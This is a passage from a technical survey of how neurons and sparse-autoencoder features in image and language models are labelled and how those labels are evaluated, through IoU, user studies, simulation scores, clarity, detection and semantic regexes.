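| Closed vocabulary | 0.029 | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Open vocabulary | 0.077 | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The closed-vocabulary labels all included "bird", and many were only that word. Their IoU was low because they covered too many locations. On average, they covered 67% of the locations where the unit was active, but the unit was active at only 3.3% of the locations they covered. The open-vocabulary labels covered 19% of the active locations, and the unit was active at 13% of the locations they covered.

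Participants could not have seen this problem, because the regions where the unit is inactive were hidden. If a unit is active on the heads of birds, the visible regions show heads, which plainly contain the concept "bird", but not the bodies and wings. The alignment rating therefore reflects how well a label covers the active regions, with no penalty for covering inactive ones. In the table, the methods rank in the same order by alignment rating as by share of active locations covered.

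Relevance has a different weakness, because it depends on the concept and the network's task and hardly at all on the unit. A species name helps to tell species apart even if it labels the wrong unit. The open-vocabulary method's concept list was full of species and coloured body parts, so its labels were likely to do well on this question whether or not they matched their units.

Ratings and IoU agreed better for the second network in the study, a ResNet-18 trained on scenes:

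| Source of marks | IoU | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 0.070 | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Closed vocabulary | 0.065 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Open vocabulary | 0.079 | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |

Here, the closed-vocabulary labels had the lowest IoU and the lowest ratings for alignment and precision. COCO has no name, or only a broader one, for many things that matter in a scene, such as particular kinds of furniture, so the labels were often too general or too specific. No single word fits every image in a scene dataset the way "bird" fits every image in a bird dataset.

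### Why a one-concept label gains from the scale

La Rosa and Gilpin had not expected "bird" to do so well, and they looked through the answers for reasons. One reason is that the scale counts how many of a label's concepts fit. A participant can give a three-concept label a middling rating when one concept fits, but with a single concept the only sensible answers are "none" and "all". A participant who finds "bird" slightly too general for a picture of a wing has to choose between the two, and La Rosa and Gilpin saw that participants tended to choose "all".

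They also think people without expertise find it hard to object to the word "bird" when every image shows one. Participants saw a random selection of questions, so some never saw a more specific label that might have made "bird" look vague.

A longer label can get a lower rating on this scale even if every concept in it is correct. Suppose a unit is active on beaks in 90% of its images and on branches in the other 10%. "Beak OR branch" is more accurate than "beak". But if participants see five of the unit's images chosen at random, there is a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that none shows a branch. A careful participant would then rate "beak" at 5 and "beak OR branch" at about 3. Adding an OR term for a rarer part of a unit's behaviour raises the label's IoU but will usually lower its rating.

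La Rosa and Gilpin considered asking people to grade overall alignment rather than count concepts. They decided against it because people without a research background would have needed so many worked examples to use the scale consistently that the examples might have biased them.

The averages are also less certain than one would expect from the number of participants. The pool contained 60 questions for each network, each about a different unit, so no two methods were rated on the same unit. If the questions were evenly spread over three methods and three criteria, each average in the tables covers about 160 ratings but only about seven units. A few easy units in one group could account for a difference of half a point, such as the one between 3.83 and 3.32.

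La Rosa and Gilpin decided against having participants rank several labels for the same unit, because labels derived from ADE20k would have looked absurd beside photographs of birds. That objection doesn't apply to the scene network, where all three methods used the same photographs, but the researchers wanted both halves of the survey to work the same way.

La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that automated measures should remain the main way to evaluate neuron labels, with user studies for qualities that are hard to compute, such as relevance. Some participants said they struggled with noisy, low-resolution images and would have liked more guidance. La Rosa and Gilpin also acknowledge that logical formulas require expertise, so for now they are useful only to people who build or train the network themselves.

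### What raters learn from the most active images

Researchers have long shown people the images that activate a unit most, next to one or more descriptions, and asked how well the words match the images. Oikarinen and colleagues trace this practice to Network Dissection in 2017 and list two later methods whose developers did the same.

Such ratings measure only recall, because every image the rater sees activates the unit. A label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds to pets, can therefore get the highest rating.

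The procedure also leaves out weaker activations. If a unit for tennis courts is also moderately active on swimming pools, no pool will appear among its top images, and a label that mentions pools will look worse than one that doesn't.

### Marking images instead of judging labels

Oikarinen and colleagues avoided both problems by asking raters about images instead of units. Raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and selected those that contained a given concept, such as a ground beetle. The researchers then computed the correlation between the raters' selections and the unit's activations on the same images. A label scores well only if the unit is more active on images with the concept than on images without it.

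Having three raters mark each of the 50,000 images in the dataset would have cost $600 for a single label, at $0.004 per mark. Rating a random sample would cost less, but it doesn't help much because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, a random sample of 90 images has only about a one in eleven chance of including it.

The researchers therefore chose the images in a way that favours informative ones:

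1. SigLIP, the model that matches images with text, estimates how likely it is that the concept is present in each image.
2. For each image, multiply this estimate by the unit's activation, after putting both on a standard scale centred on their averages.
3. Draw 90 images at random, with a higher chance for images where the product is large. Every image keeps at least a small chance.
4. Ask two raters to mark each image.
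5. Compute the correlation, giving less weight to the kinds of image that the draw favoured.

The last step corrects for the uneven draw, so the estimate still applies to the whole dataset. In tests with known answers, the procedure was as accurate as random sampling that used about 30 times as many images.

Raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13%, even though they had picked clear concepts such as "lizard" for the test. For a concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 images, that rate would give about 44 correct marks and 6,500 false ones. They therefore treated the marks as evidence and combined them with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept was before anyone looked. If η is the error rate, π is the prior and both raters mark the image, the probability that the concept is really there is

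(1 − η)² × π / ((1 − η)² × π + η² × (1 − π))

This comes to 31% with a prior of 1% and 98% with a prior of 50%. Oikarinen and colleagues reported two versions of the results, one with a prior of 1% for every image and one with SigLIP's estimate as the prior. The second version was closer to the true correlation in their tests, but it mixes people's judgements with a model's estimates.

### Results for five labelling methods

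The full study covered 100 randomly chosen units in each of two image networks, with five labels per unit from five methods. It cost $720, and the researchers estimate that simpler sampling and averaging would have cost $108,000 for the same accuracy. The methods were:

- Linear Explanations, which here gives a single concept and fits it to the whole range of activations
- CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that matches images with text to pick a concept from a list
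- INVERT, limited to one concept
- Describe-and-Dissect, in which a language model writes a detailed description based on the most active images
- MAIA, a language-model agent that can inspect active images and generate or edit others to test its ideas

The table gives the average correlation between the labels and the activations:

| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 1% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
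|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, but its lead of 0.02 over Describe-and-Dissect in the first column could be due to chance, since the standard errors are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02. The method may also benefit from using SigLIP to choose its concepts, because SigLIP supplies the prior in two of the columns. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.028 with the 1% prior and 0.052 with SigLIP's. The columns with the 1% prior are the fairer comparison, though SigLIP helped to select the images there too.

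All the correlations are low. Even the best method's labels account for only a small part of the variation in the units' activations across images, which is consistent with the formulas' low IoU scores.

Oikarinen and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the two methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones, since their descriptions are sometimes very accurate and detailed. They suggest that this was partly because the language models were given only highly activating inputs, so their descriptions tended to be too specific and missed weaker activations. The other reason they suggest is that the quality of these descriptions varied more. All five methods mostly produced relevant labels, but the more complicated ones failed badly on some units, which lowered their average.

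The first reason fits the kind of description that would have scored well in recall-based ratings. A description such as "a brown dog lying on grass next to a red ball" may match every top image of a unit that is active on dogs in general. Raters who saw only those images would be impressed by the detail. In this study, the same description would score lower for every dog it leaves out.

Raters may also have found detailed descriptions harder to apply. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowdsourced workers are not experts, so the study may favour simple descriptions over complex ones that need specialist knowledge. The interface included an instruction to search the web for unfamiliar words, but raters earned only a few cents for 15 images, so they had little reason to spend time on it. A low score can therefore mean either that the label is wrong about the unit or that people could not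 use it correctly, and the correlation alone does not show which. Having specialists mark the same images could separate the two explanations.

Oikarinen and colleagues left labels that join several concepts out of the human part of their study because each concept in a formula needs its own set of marks, which raises the cost. Including these labels would have shown whether longer formulas are more accurate when people supply the marks. But if the researchers had combined the marks by computer, as in their automated scoring, the results would not have shown whether people can read a formula, because no rater would have had to work one out.

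A label's length also depends on its wording, not only on its number of concepts. The five methods labelled the same units, and the two that used language models produced longer labels than the other three. The longer labels had no general advantage on these units. But the methods also differed in how they selected a label's content, so the result does not show the effect of shortening a MAIA description while keeping its meaning.

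### Two annotators who beat the algorithm

In a test closer to everyday use, Harth asked two people to predict where a unit would be active and compared their predictions with those of his search algorithm. Both participants had taken a course in computer science or statistics and had done well in a pilot study.

Each annotator worked on two units of ResNet-18, spending 40 minutes per unit with a web application that showed images and the cells where the unit was active. The annotator could draw a prediction on an image and see the resulting ImRoU, Harth's corrected version of IoU. For the test, the annotator drew predictions on 60 new images without seeing the answers.

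Harth left out the many images in which the unit was completely inactive because they would have made the task tedious. The annotators therefore only had to predict where a unit was active, not whether it was active at all. He reran the algorithm on the reduced set to keep the comparison fair, and its average ImRoU over all units rose from 0.089 to 0.158, which shows how much easier the task is without the inactive images.

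The annotators scored higher than the algorithm on all four units, by about 27% on average. For one of their two units, they could also see the cells that the algorithm's formula covered, though not the formula itself. They beat the algorithm by 26% with this help and by 28% without it. That difference is too small to interpret with only four units, but it gives no evidence that the algorithm's output helped people who could already study examples.

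Afterwards, the annotators described each unit in one or two sentences. Harth found their descriptions substantially similar to the formulas, in that both named much the same kinds of object. The descriptions were more specific about which part of an object or scene mattered:

- "the area where you can sit and reach a table"
- "where you would sit on a bed"
- "potted plants in the forefront of images"
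- "rectangles on the face of things"

Formulas made from Broden's concepts cannot express most of what the annotators described. Harth wondered whether formulas score poorly because they lack the right connectors or because Broden lacks the right concepts, and the descriptions suggest both. One annotator mentioned the front left pocket of a pool table, which a connector for "left of" could capture. Describing rectangles would require annotations for shapes, but Broden's annotations are for objects.

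Unit 353 shows the difference best. The annotator could see the algorithm's predictions for this unit and thought they simply picked out tables and chairs. The unit seemed to respond more to places within reach of a surface. It was often inactive on a chair by itself, but when the chair was beside an end table, it was active in the space above the seat and on the nearest part of the table. On a sofa or bed, it was active only on the side by the table.

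One of Harth's added connectors, CLOSE TO, was meant for cases like this. It restricts a concept to cells within two cells of another concept. But two objects can be close together in a photograph and far apart in the room, so the connector only roughly approximates reach. The algorithm did not use it for unit 353. The only added connector it chose was EXPAND, which slightly widens a concept's area.

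The annotators made their predictions from 40 minutes of examples and wrote their descriptions afterwards, so the result is encouraging but indirect evidence that a ten-word phrase in plain language can contain more than a formula. After the test, the annotator for unit 353 also began to suspect that the unit responded more strongly to the side nearest the camera, but was not sure. Harth did not give the descriptions to a third person, so it is unknown how much of the annotators' advantage a reader would gain from them.

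### Pointing at features and naming them

In a much larger study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people understand parts of a network from images alone. They analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people. None of the participants saw a text label, but some had to write one.

The study was about features rather than units. A feature is a direction in a network's activations, meaning a particular mixture of units. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a large set. They hope that each feature responds to one thing, even where single units respond to several.

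Colin and colleagues first showed that an earlier type of experiment was flawed. In that experiment, people looked at images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it. Guessing should be right 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which contain little or no information about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The first network had appeared easier to understand, with 83% correct answers against 80%, but the second network's score was further above its new baseline.

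In a test of a label's usefulness, if people can reach 60% without real information, then 65% with a label is a gain of only 5 points. Comparing it with 50% would make the gain look three times as large, at 15 points.

In the new experiment, participants saw a computer-generated image that activates the feature strongly, nine photographs that do the same, and heat maps of where the feature was active in each. They then did one of two tasks. In the first, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The score compares the activation at that place with the photograph's average:

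- If the click has a higher activation than a share p of the photograph, and the average activation is higher than a share m, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) for a click above the average.
- For a click below the average, it is 0.5 × p/m.

A click where the feature has average activation gets a score of 0.5, whether the feature is active in one small spot or over half the image. If the average activation is at the 70th percentile and the activation at the click is at the 85th, the score is 0.75.

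In the second task, participants described the feature in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues used language and image models to measure how well each description matched the most active parts of the nine photographs, and how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Random descriptions would score about 0.19 on the first measure.

| Network | Clicks (out of 100) | Match with images | Agreement between people | Confidence |
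|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two ViT networks learned from images with class labels. The other four are foundation models, which learn general-purpose representations from very large collections of data without such labels. People understood the features of all four less well than those of ViT-B, the network of the same size trained with labels. Differences in classification or segmentation performance did not explain the gap.

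Networks whose features are active in small, well-defined areas did better on all three measures. The correlations are between 0.82 and 0.99, but they come from only six networks, and adding a seventh could change them a lot. Colin and colleagues suggest that a compact area gives people something definite to point to and name. When a feature is spread over half the image, people have to guess what the active regions have in common.

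The clicking task provides a baseline for labels that the rating studies lack. People who see a few examples can already locate many features well above chance. A natural next experiment would give half of the participants a label as well and test whether they do better. The baseline would be lower for people who have a label and no examples.

In the writing task, people were far from agreeing on a label. Their confidence was also a poor guide to how well they did. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for clicks and agreement. Towers and colleagues similarly found that people who read explanations of game-playing agents often felt they understood more than they did.

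The image-matching task has the same weakness as recall-based ratings, since it uses only the photographs that activate a feature most. The clicking task is stricter because it uses new photographs, but those also came from images for which the feature was important. Neither task tested whether people could recognise when a feature is inactive.

### Descriptions that people wrote and then used

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) includes a survey of sixteen people on two features from a sparse autoencoder for an image network. Participants looked at images that activate a feature and wrote down what they thought it responded to. They then used their own description to predict the feature's activation in new images, on a scale from 0 to 2.

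The purpose was to check an automated version of the same task. In that version, one model writes captions for small patches of each image. A language model called Gemma reads the captions and the activations, infers what the feature responds to, and predicts the activations of further patches from their captions. For both Gemma and the participants, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations:

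| Feature | Gemma | Participants (average ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 ± 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 ± 0.31 |

Most people identified branches and water correctly but found the predictions harder, and their scores for water in particular varied widely. So people can name a feature correctly and still predict poorly. Two people can both write "water" and disagree about whether wet sand or a reflection counts.

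Images that were hard for Gemma also tended to be hard for people (correlation 0.62 over 14 images, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues take this as support for the automated score but acknowledge that the estimate is imprecise. The two features in the survey may also have been unusually easy. Gemma's average score was between 0.28 and 0.43 across the autoencoders of this type that the researchers tested, although those scores used a finer scale of activations. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how people cope with features that have no simple name.

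Chiaburu and colleagues separately analysed the six of the 20 test images that did not activate the feature at all. Gemma recognised four of them. Seven of the 16 participants recognised all or almost all of them, and had written more detailed descriptions than the other participants. This is consistent with detail helping people to rule out false positives. For example, someone who wrote "thin bare branches against the sky" has more reason to answer 0 for a leafy hedge than someone who wrote "plants".

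The participants chose how much to write, though, and those who wrote their descriptions more carefully may also have made their predictions more carefully. To find out whether the detail itself helped, researchers would have to randomly assign people short or long descriptions of the same feature. None of the studies described here did this for features or units, with either formulas or sentences.

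## Sentence descriptions of language-model features

Researchers who study language models usually have another language model describe a neuron or feature in an ordinary sentence. A sentence can express things that a fixed list of concepts leaves out, such as the vertical rails that Mu and Andreas saw. But a sentence has no label mask, so a person or a model has to decide whether it applies to each text. Its length also doesn't reliably show how much it covers. Each OR term in a formula adds to the count of concepts, but the four-word description "words related to food" covers thousands of words.

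### Writing a sentence and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller language model. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron has one activation per token. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and find those on which the neuron is most active.
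2. Show GPT-4 the tokens of such texts with their activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give only the description to GPT-4 again and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some test texts. This is the simulation step.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The correlation is the same kind of score that Oikarinen and colleagues later computed for image models. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain that random test texts cause difficulties because most neurons are rarely active. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random texts.

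They had a stricter score too, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones inside GPT-2 XL:

score = 1 − D(simulated)/D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the model's next-token predictions change when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. A score of 1 means the simulated activations leave the predictions unchanged, and a score of 0 means they do no better than the average. This score takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

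OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of GPT-4's 307,200 neuron descriptions scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than people's.

Bills and colleagues considered whether a description could score well in a way that people can't interpret. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues checked this and found that people preferred higher-scoring descriptions. This is reassuring, but a preference doesn't show that people could themselves predict the activations.

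OpenAI also acknowledged that some neurons may be too complex for a short description. A neuron may respond to many distinct concepts, or to a single concept that people have no word for.

### A short phrase that covers too much

Part of the vagueness may come from the instructions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reprints the prompt in which Bills and colleagues told GPT-4 to write a single sentence and not to list example words. One of the prompt's three example answers is "phrases related to community", for a neuron that is active on "in this together", most strongly on "this". That description would also cover "parish council" and "neighbourhood watch".

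In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of the GPT-2 XL descriptions. They ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza or both. The word "specifically" causes a similar problem, because a reader of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" can't tell whether the neuron should be active on a question mark.

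Simulation can easily fail to show that a label is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five strongly activating texts and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. The label would therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

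To look for such errors, Huang and colleagues had a language model list words and phrases that fit a label, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active on them. They also searched a large collection of texts for whatever activated the neuron. They ran both checks on 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with a simulation score of at least 0.8. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50, so even the best-scoring labels were wrong about a third of the time and missed half of the activity. Within this group, higher simulation scores did not go with better results (correlation −0.1).

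Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give a real example of a label that is too broad. The feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under her belt", but its automatic label was just "belt". They measure this kind of error with a score called clarity. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with those on randomly chosen ones:

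clarity = |2P − 1|

P is the probability that a text written for the label activates the feature more than a random text does. Suppose the model writes 20 texts for "belt", and 19 are about clothing. Only the other one, which uses the idiom, activates the feature, and none of the random texts activate it. If ties count as half, P is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and clarity is 0.05.

### A long list that covers too little

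A label can also fit little beyond the texts that the explainer model saw. Suppose a feature responds to all seven days of the week, but the strongest examples happen to mention only three. The explainer might label it "Monday, Friday and Sunday", which is longer and less accurate than "days of the week".

Clarity doesn't reveal the error, because every text written for the label mentions one of the three days and activates the feature. Simulation may not reveal it either if the test texts come from the same strongest examples. Detection, one of the scores that Boggust and colleagues use, is better suited to finding it. A language model judges whether the label fits each of 50 activating texts, drawn from the whole range of activations, and 50 random texts. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on the two groups.

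If all days are equally common, the label fits about 21 of the 50 activating texts. If it fits none of the random ones, detection is (0.42 + 1)/2 = 0.71. The two labels therefore have opposite results:

| Label | What activates the feature | Clarity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "belt" | "under someone's belt" | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| "Monday, Friday and Sunday" | All days of the week | 1.00 | 0.71 |

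These numbers are idealised. "Belt" gets a perfect detection score because every activating text contains the word and, in this example, no random text does. A much broader label, such as "common nouns", would fit many random texts, so its detection score would fall as well.

Some labels are too broad and too narrow at once. Huang and colleagues checked one neuron's label, "technology-related words, specifically focusing on Linux and robots". The neuron was inactive on "Ubuntu", a version of Linux, but active in a sentence about a restraining order.

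### Scoring several qualities at once

Puri and colleagues combine clarity with three other scores:

- **Responsiveness** uses the same formula as clarity, but with existing texts that a language model has judged to fit the label or not.
- **Purity** is the average precision among the most active texts, measured at each text that fits the label. It falls if unrelated texts also activate the feature strongly.
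- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept. If 10% of its texts contain the concept with the feature switched off and 28% do at the most effective setting, faithfulness is (0.28 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.2.

The "belt" label had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Another feature's label named its main concept correctly but had low purity because the feature also responded to other things. A longer label could help in the second case, since Puri and colleagues allow a feature to respond to unrelated topics as long as its label describes all of them.

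They also examined existing labels for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer language model. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores scored only slightly better than the rest of the sample on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Selecting labels by simulation score alone can therefore favour labels that leave out part of what a neuron does.

Features from sparse autoencoders presented a different problem. These are the average scores for one layer of Gemma-2-2b, with labels from the same method:

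| What the label describes | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The features responded more selectively than the neurons, but texts generated from the features' labels were less likely to activate them. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder splits concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words. A feature with a single meaning may therefore need a long label, because a short one would describe a broader concept.

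All four scores depend on a language model's judgement. Puri and colleagues inspected 50 features by hand and confirmed that the layer with the lowest clarity, responsiveness and purity was highly polysemantic. GPT-4o mini, which did most of the rating, agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 89% of all texts but on only 45% of those that GPT-4o rated a partial fit. Vague labels probably produce many partial fits, which the responsiveness and purity scores leave out.

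### Several sentences for one neuron

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, describe automatic explanations as often too broad and blind to polysemanticity. One response is to give each neuron several descriptions. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. Sample 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, instead of using only the very strongest.
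2. Sort the texts into five groups by similarity of meaning.
3. Have a language model describe what the strongest examples in each group have in common.

They score each description by AUC, the probability that a text written for it activates the neuron more than a control text does. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives the average for the best of the five descriptions and for all five, next to an earlier method that writes one:

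| What the descriptions cover | Best of five | All five | One description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scores 0.85 and the single description from Bills and colleagues scores 0.64, but part of the gap comes from choosing the best of five attempts. When Kopf and colleagues gave neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still reached 0.65. PRISM's best description is therefore 0.20 above what random descriptions achieve, while the single description is about 0.14 above chance. For autoencoder features, there was no improvement.

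A reader who receives all five descriptions has more to read and doesn't know which is best. However, the average of 0.65 may understate the descriptions' quality, because each is supposed to cover only part of the neuron's behaviour. Measuring how much of the activity the five cover together, and how many random texts they wrongly include, would be more informative.

Always writing five descriptions also produces repetition. For one feature that responds to units of time, almost every description mentioned them. Kopf and colleagues measure how similar the five descriptions are, which could help identify sets that a single sentence could replace.

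Their check with a person involved only one co-author, who labeled each group of texts for six features without seeing the automatic descriptions. The language model's labels were wordier and gave more context than the co-author's. Nobody used either set of labels to predict activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) also addresses polysemantic neurons. It uses several language-model agents, the first of which drafts broad explanations from strongly activating texts.

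### A structured language for labels

Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than ordinary sentences. Boggust and colleagues developed something in between. They looked through thousands of features by hand and designed a small language for the patterns they found. Its labels, called semantic regexes, resemble the regular expressions that programmers use to search text, but they can also refer to meanings. There are three basic elements:

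| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact characters | "a splash of color" |
| `[:lexeme color:]` | Any form of the word | "a coloring book" |
| `[:field color:]` | Words for things of this kind | "blue jeans" |

Elements written in a row match in sequence, so `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` matches "7 p.m." A vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. A label can also specify a context, so `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".

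Boggust and colleagues compared these labels with two kinds of ordinary sentence, all written by GPT-4o mini. One kind used the prompt from Bills and colleagues with five example texts, and the other used a later prompt with 20. The scores are for features of GPT-2 Small, while the median lengths also include features of Gemma-2-2B:

| Label | Length in characters | Clarity | Detection | Purity | Faithfulness |
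|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, earlier prompt | 55 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Sentence, later prompt | 139 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Semantic regex | 41 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The longer sentences scored higher than the shorter ones on every measure, but length may not be the reason, because they came from different prompts and different numbers of examples. The number of examples alone probably doesn't explain the gap in clarity, since Puri and colleagues found that increasing the examples from five to 50 raised clarity for Gemma features only from 0.56 to 0.60.

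Semantic regexes had almost the same clarity as the longer sentences with less than a third of the characters. Boggust and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the two are equally accurate. Their statistical test, which allowed a 5% shortfall, supported that conclusion for clarity on all three sets of features, but for detection and responsiveness on only one set each. The regexes' purity was 0.12 lower for GPT-2 and 0.16 to 0.19 lower for the two Gemma sets. The language model that judged the labels may have misread some of the unfamiliar notation, but the gap in purity was about the same when the larger GPT-4o wrote and judged the labels.

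The notation also made labels more consistent. When given different examples of the same feature, the explainer model produced identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the shorter sentences and 0% for the longer ones. Consistent labels can help researchers notice when two features do the same thing.

Polysemantic features are still difficult to describe. The language can express a feature for clothing and the name Ernest as `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but features with a more complicated mix of meanings lead to long, incoherent lists of alternatives.

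### A test with 24 AI experts

Boggust and colleagues then tested whether people could use the labels. They recruited 24 experts from their own organisation who work with language models. Each expert saw three semantic regexes and three of the longer sentences, each for a different feature. For each label, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not.

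The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. On nine of 12 features, the average score was at least as high with the semantic regex as with the sentence.

This is a direct test of what people can do with a label, but the evidence is weak. The 24 people completed six tasks each, so only about six people saw each combination of feature and format, and one person who misunderstood a label could noticeably change an average. If the formats were equally good and there were no ties, a given format would still win on at least nine of 12 features about 7% of the time. The nine also include any ties, which makes the result less convincing. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the differences, and the sentence was substantially better on two of the remaining three features. Boggust and colleagues intended the study mainly to provide qualitative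 insight, and they say larger studies could measure the benefit statistically.

The answers show how extra words can mislead. One feature responded to forms of "expect" followed by "to", but its sentence label added that the phrase indicates anticipation about future events. One participant therefore offered as a near miss a sentence that only mentioned the phrase "expected to", and it activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, left out the misleading detail.

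In another case, the sentence label's extra words helped. For a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences, the semantic regex was `[:field days of the week:]`. Many participants who saw it wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The sentence label mentioned specific events, which prompted people to write longer phrases with higher activations, though they may not have understood the feature any better.

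Incomplete labels can also score highly on the test, because one strongly activating phrase is enough. Boggust and colleagues limited this problem by choosing features for which both labels had a detection score above 75% and seemed accurate on inspection. This made the formats easier to compare, but participants never had to choose between an accurate long label and a less accurate short one.

Length and notation changed together, so the study can't separate their effects. A short sentence such as "forms of 'expect' followed by 'to'" might have worked just as well as the semantic regex. Comparing long sentences, short sentences and semantic regexes would show whether the notation helps people or whether they benefit only from cutting unnecessary words.

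Participants needed little instruction and asked more questions about the sentences than about the semantic regexes. Boggust and colleagues take this as evidence against Huang and colleagues' concern that a more precise language would require special training. But all the participants had technical experience with language models, and many may already have known regular expressions. People without that background might find the brackets and colons harder to read than a sentence three times as long.

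## Ways to gain accuracy without losing readability

A search that maximises IoU will almost always use as many concepts as the limit allows. One remedy is to change the rule for when the search stops. Others give the search better words or connectors, so that a short label can describe more, or replace the formula, or even the unit, with something simpler.

### When to stop adding concepts

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object that researchers build formulas and grade them with the same score, which makes longer labels look better by design. They propose a second score:

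detection accuracy = (images in which the unit is active on the label) / (images that contain the label)

"Detection accuracy" originally counted an image as a detection if the neuron mask and the label mask overlapped at all. La Rosa and colleagues later used the term for precision over pixels and called the image-based score "sample coverage".

Suppose "river" appears in 100 photographs and the unit is active on the river in 60 of them, so detection accuracy is 0.60. Adding "OR bridge" brings in 50 more photographs, and the unit is active on the bridge in 20 of them, so the score falls to 80/150, or 0.53. An OR term that adds new images raises detection accuracy only if the unit detects it more often than it detects the existing label. The break-even share for IoU is much lower.

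The two scores therefore often rank short and long labels differently. In four image networks, three-concept labels had a higher IoU than single concepts for nearly every unit, but single concepts had the higher detection accuracy for 38% to 56% of units. As formulas for ResNet-18 grew from one concept to ten, average IoU generally rose and average detection accuracy generally fell.

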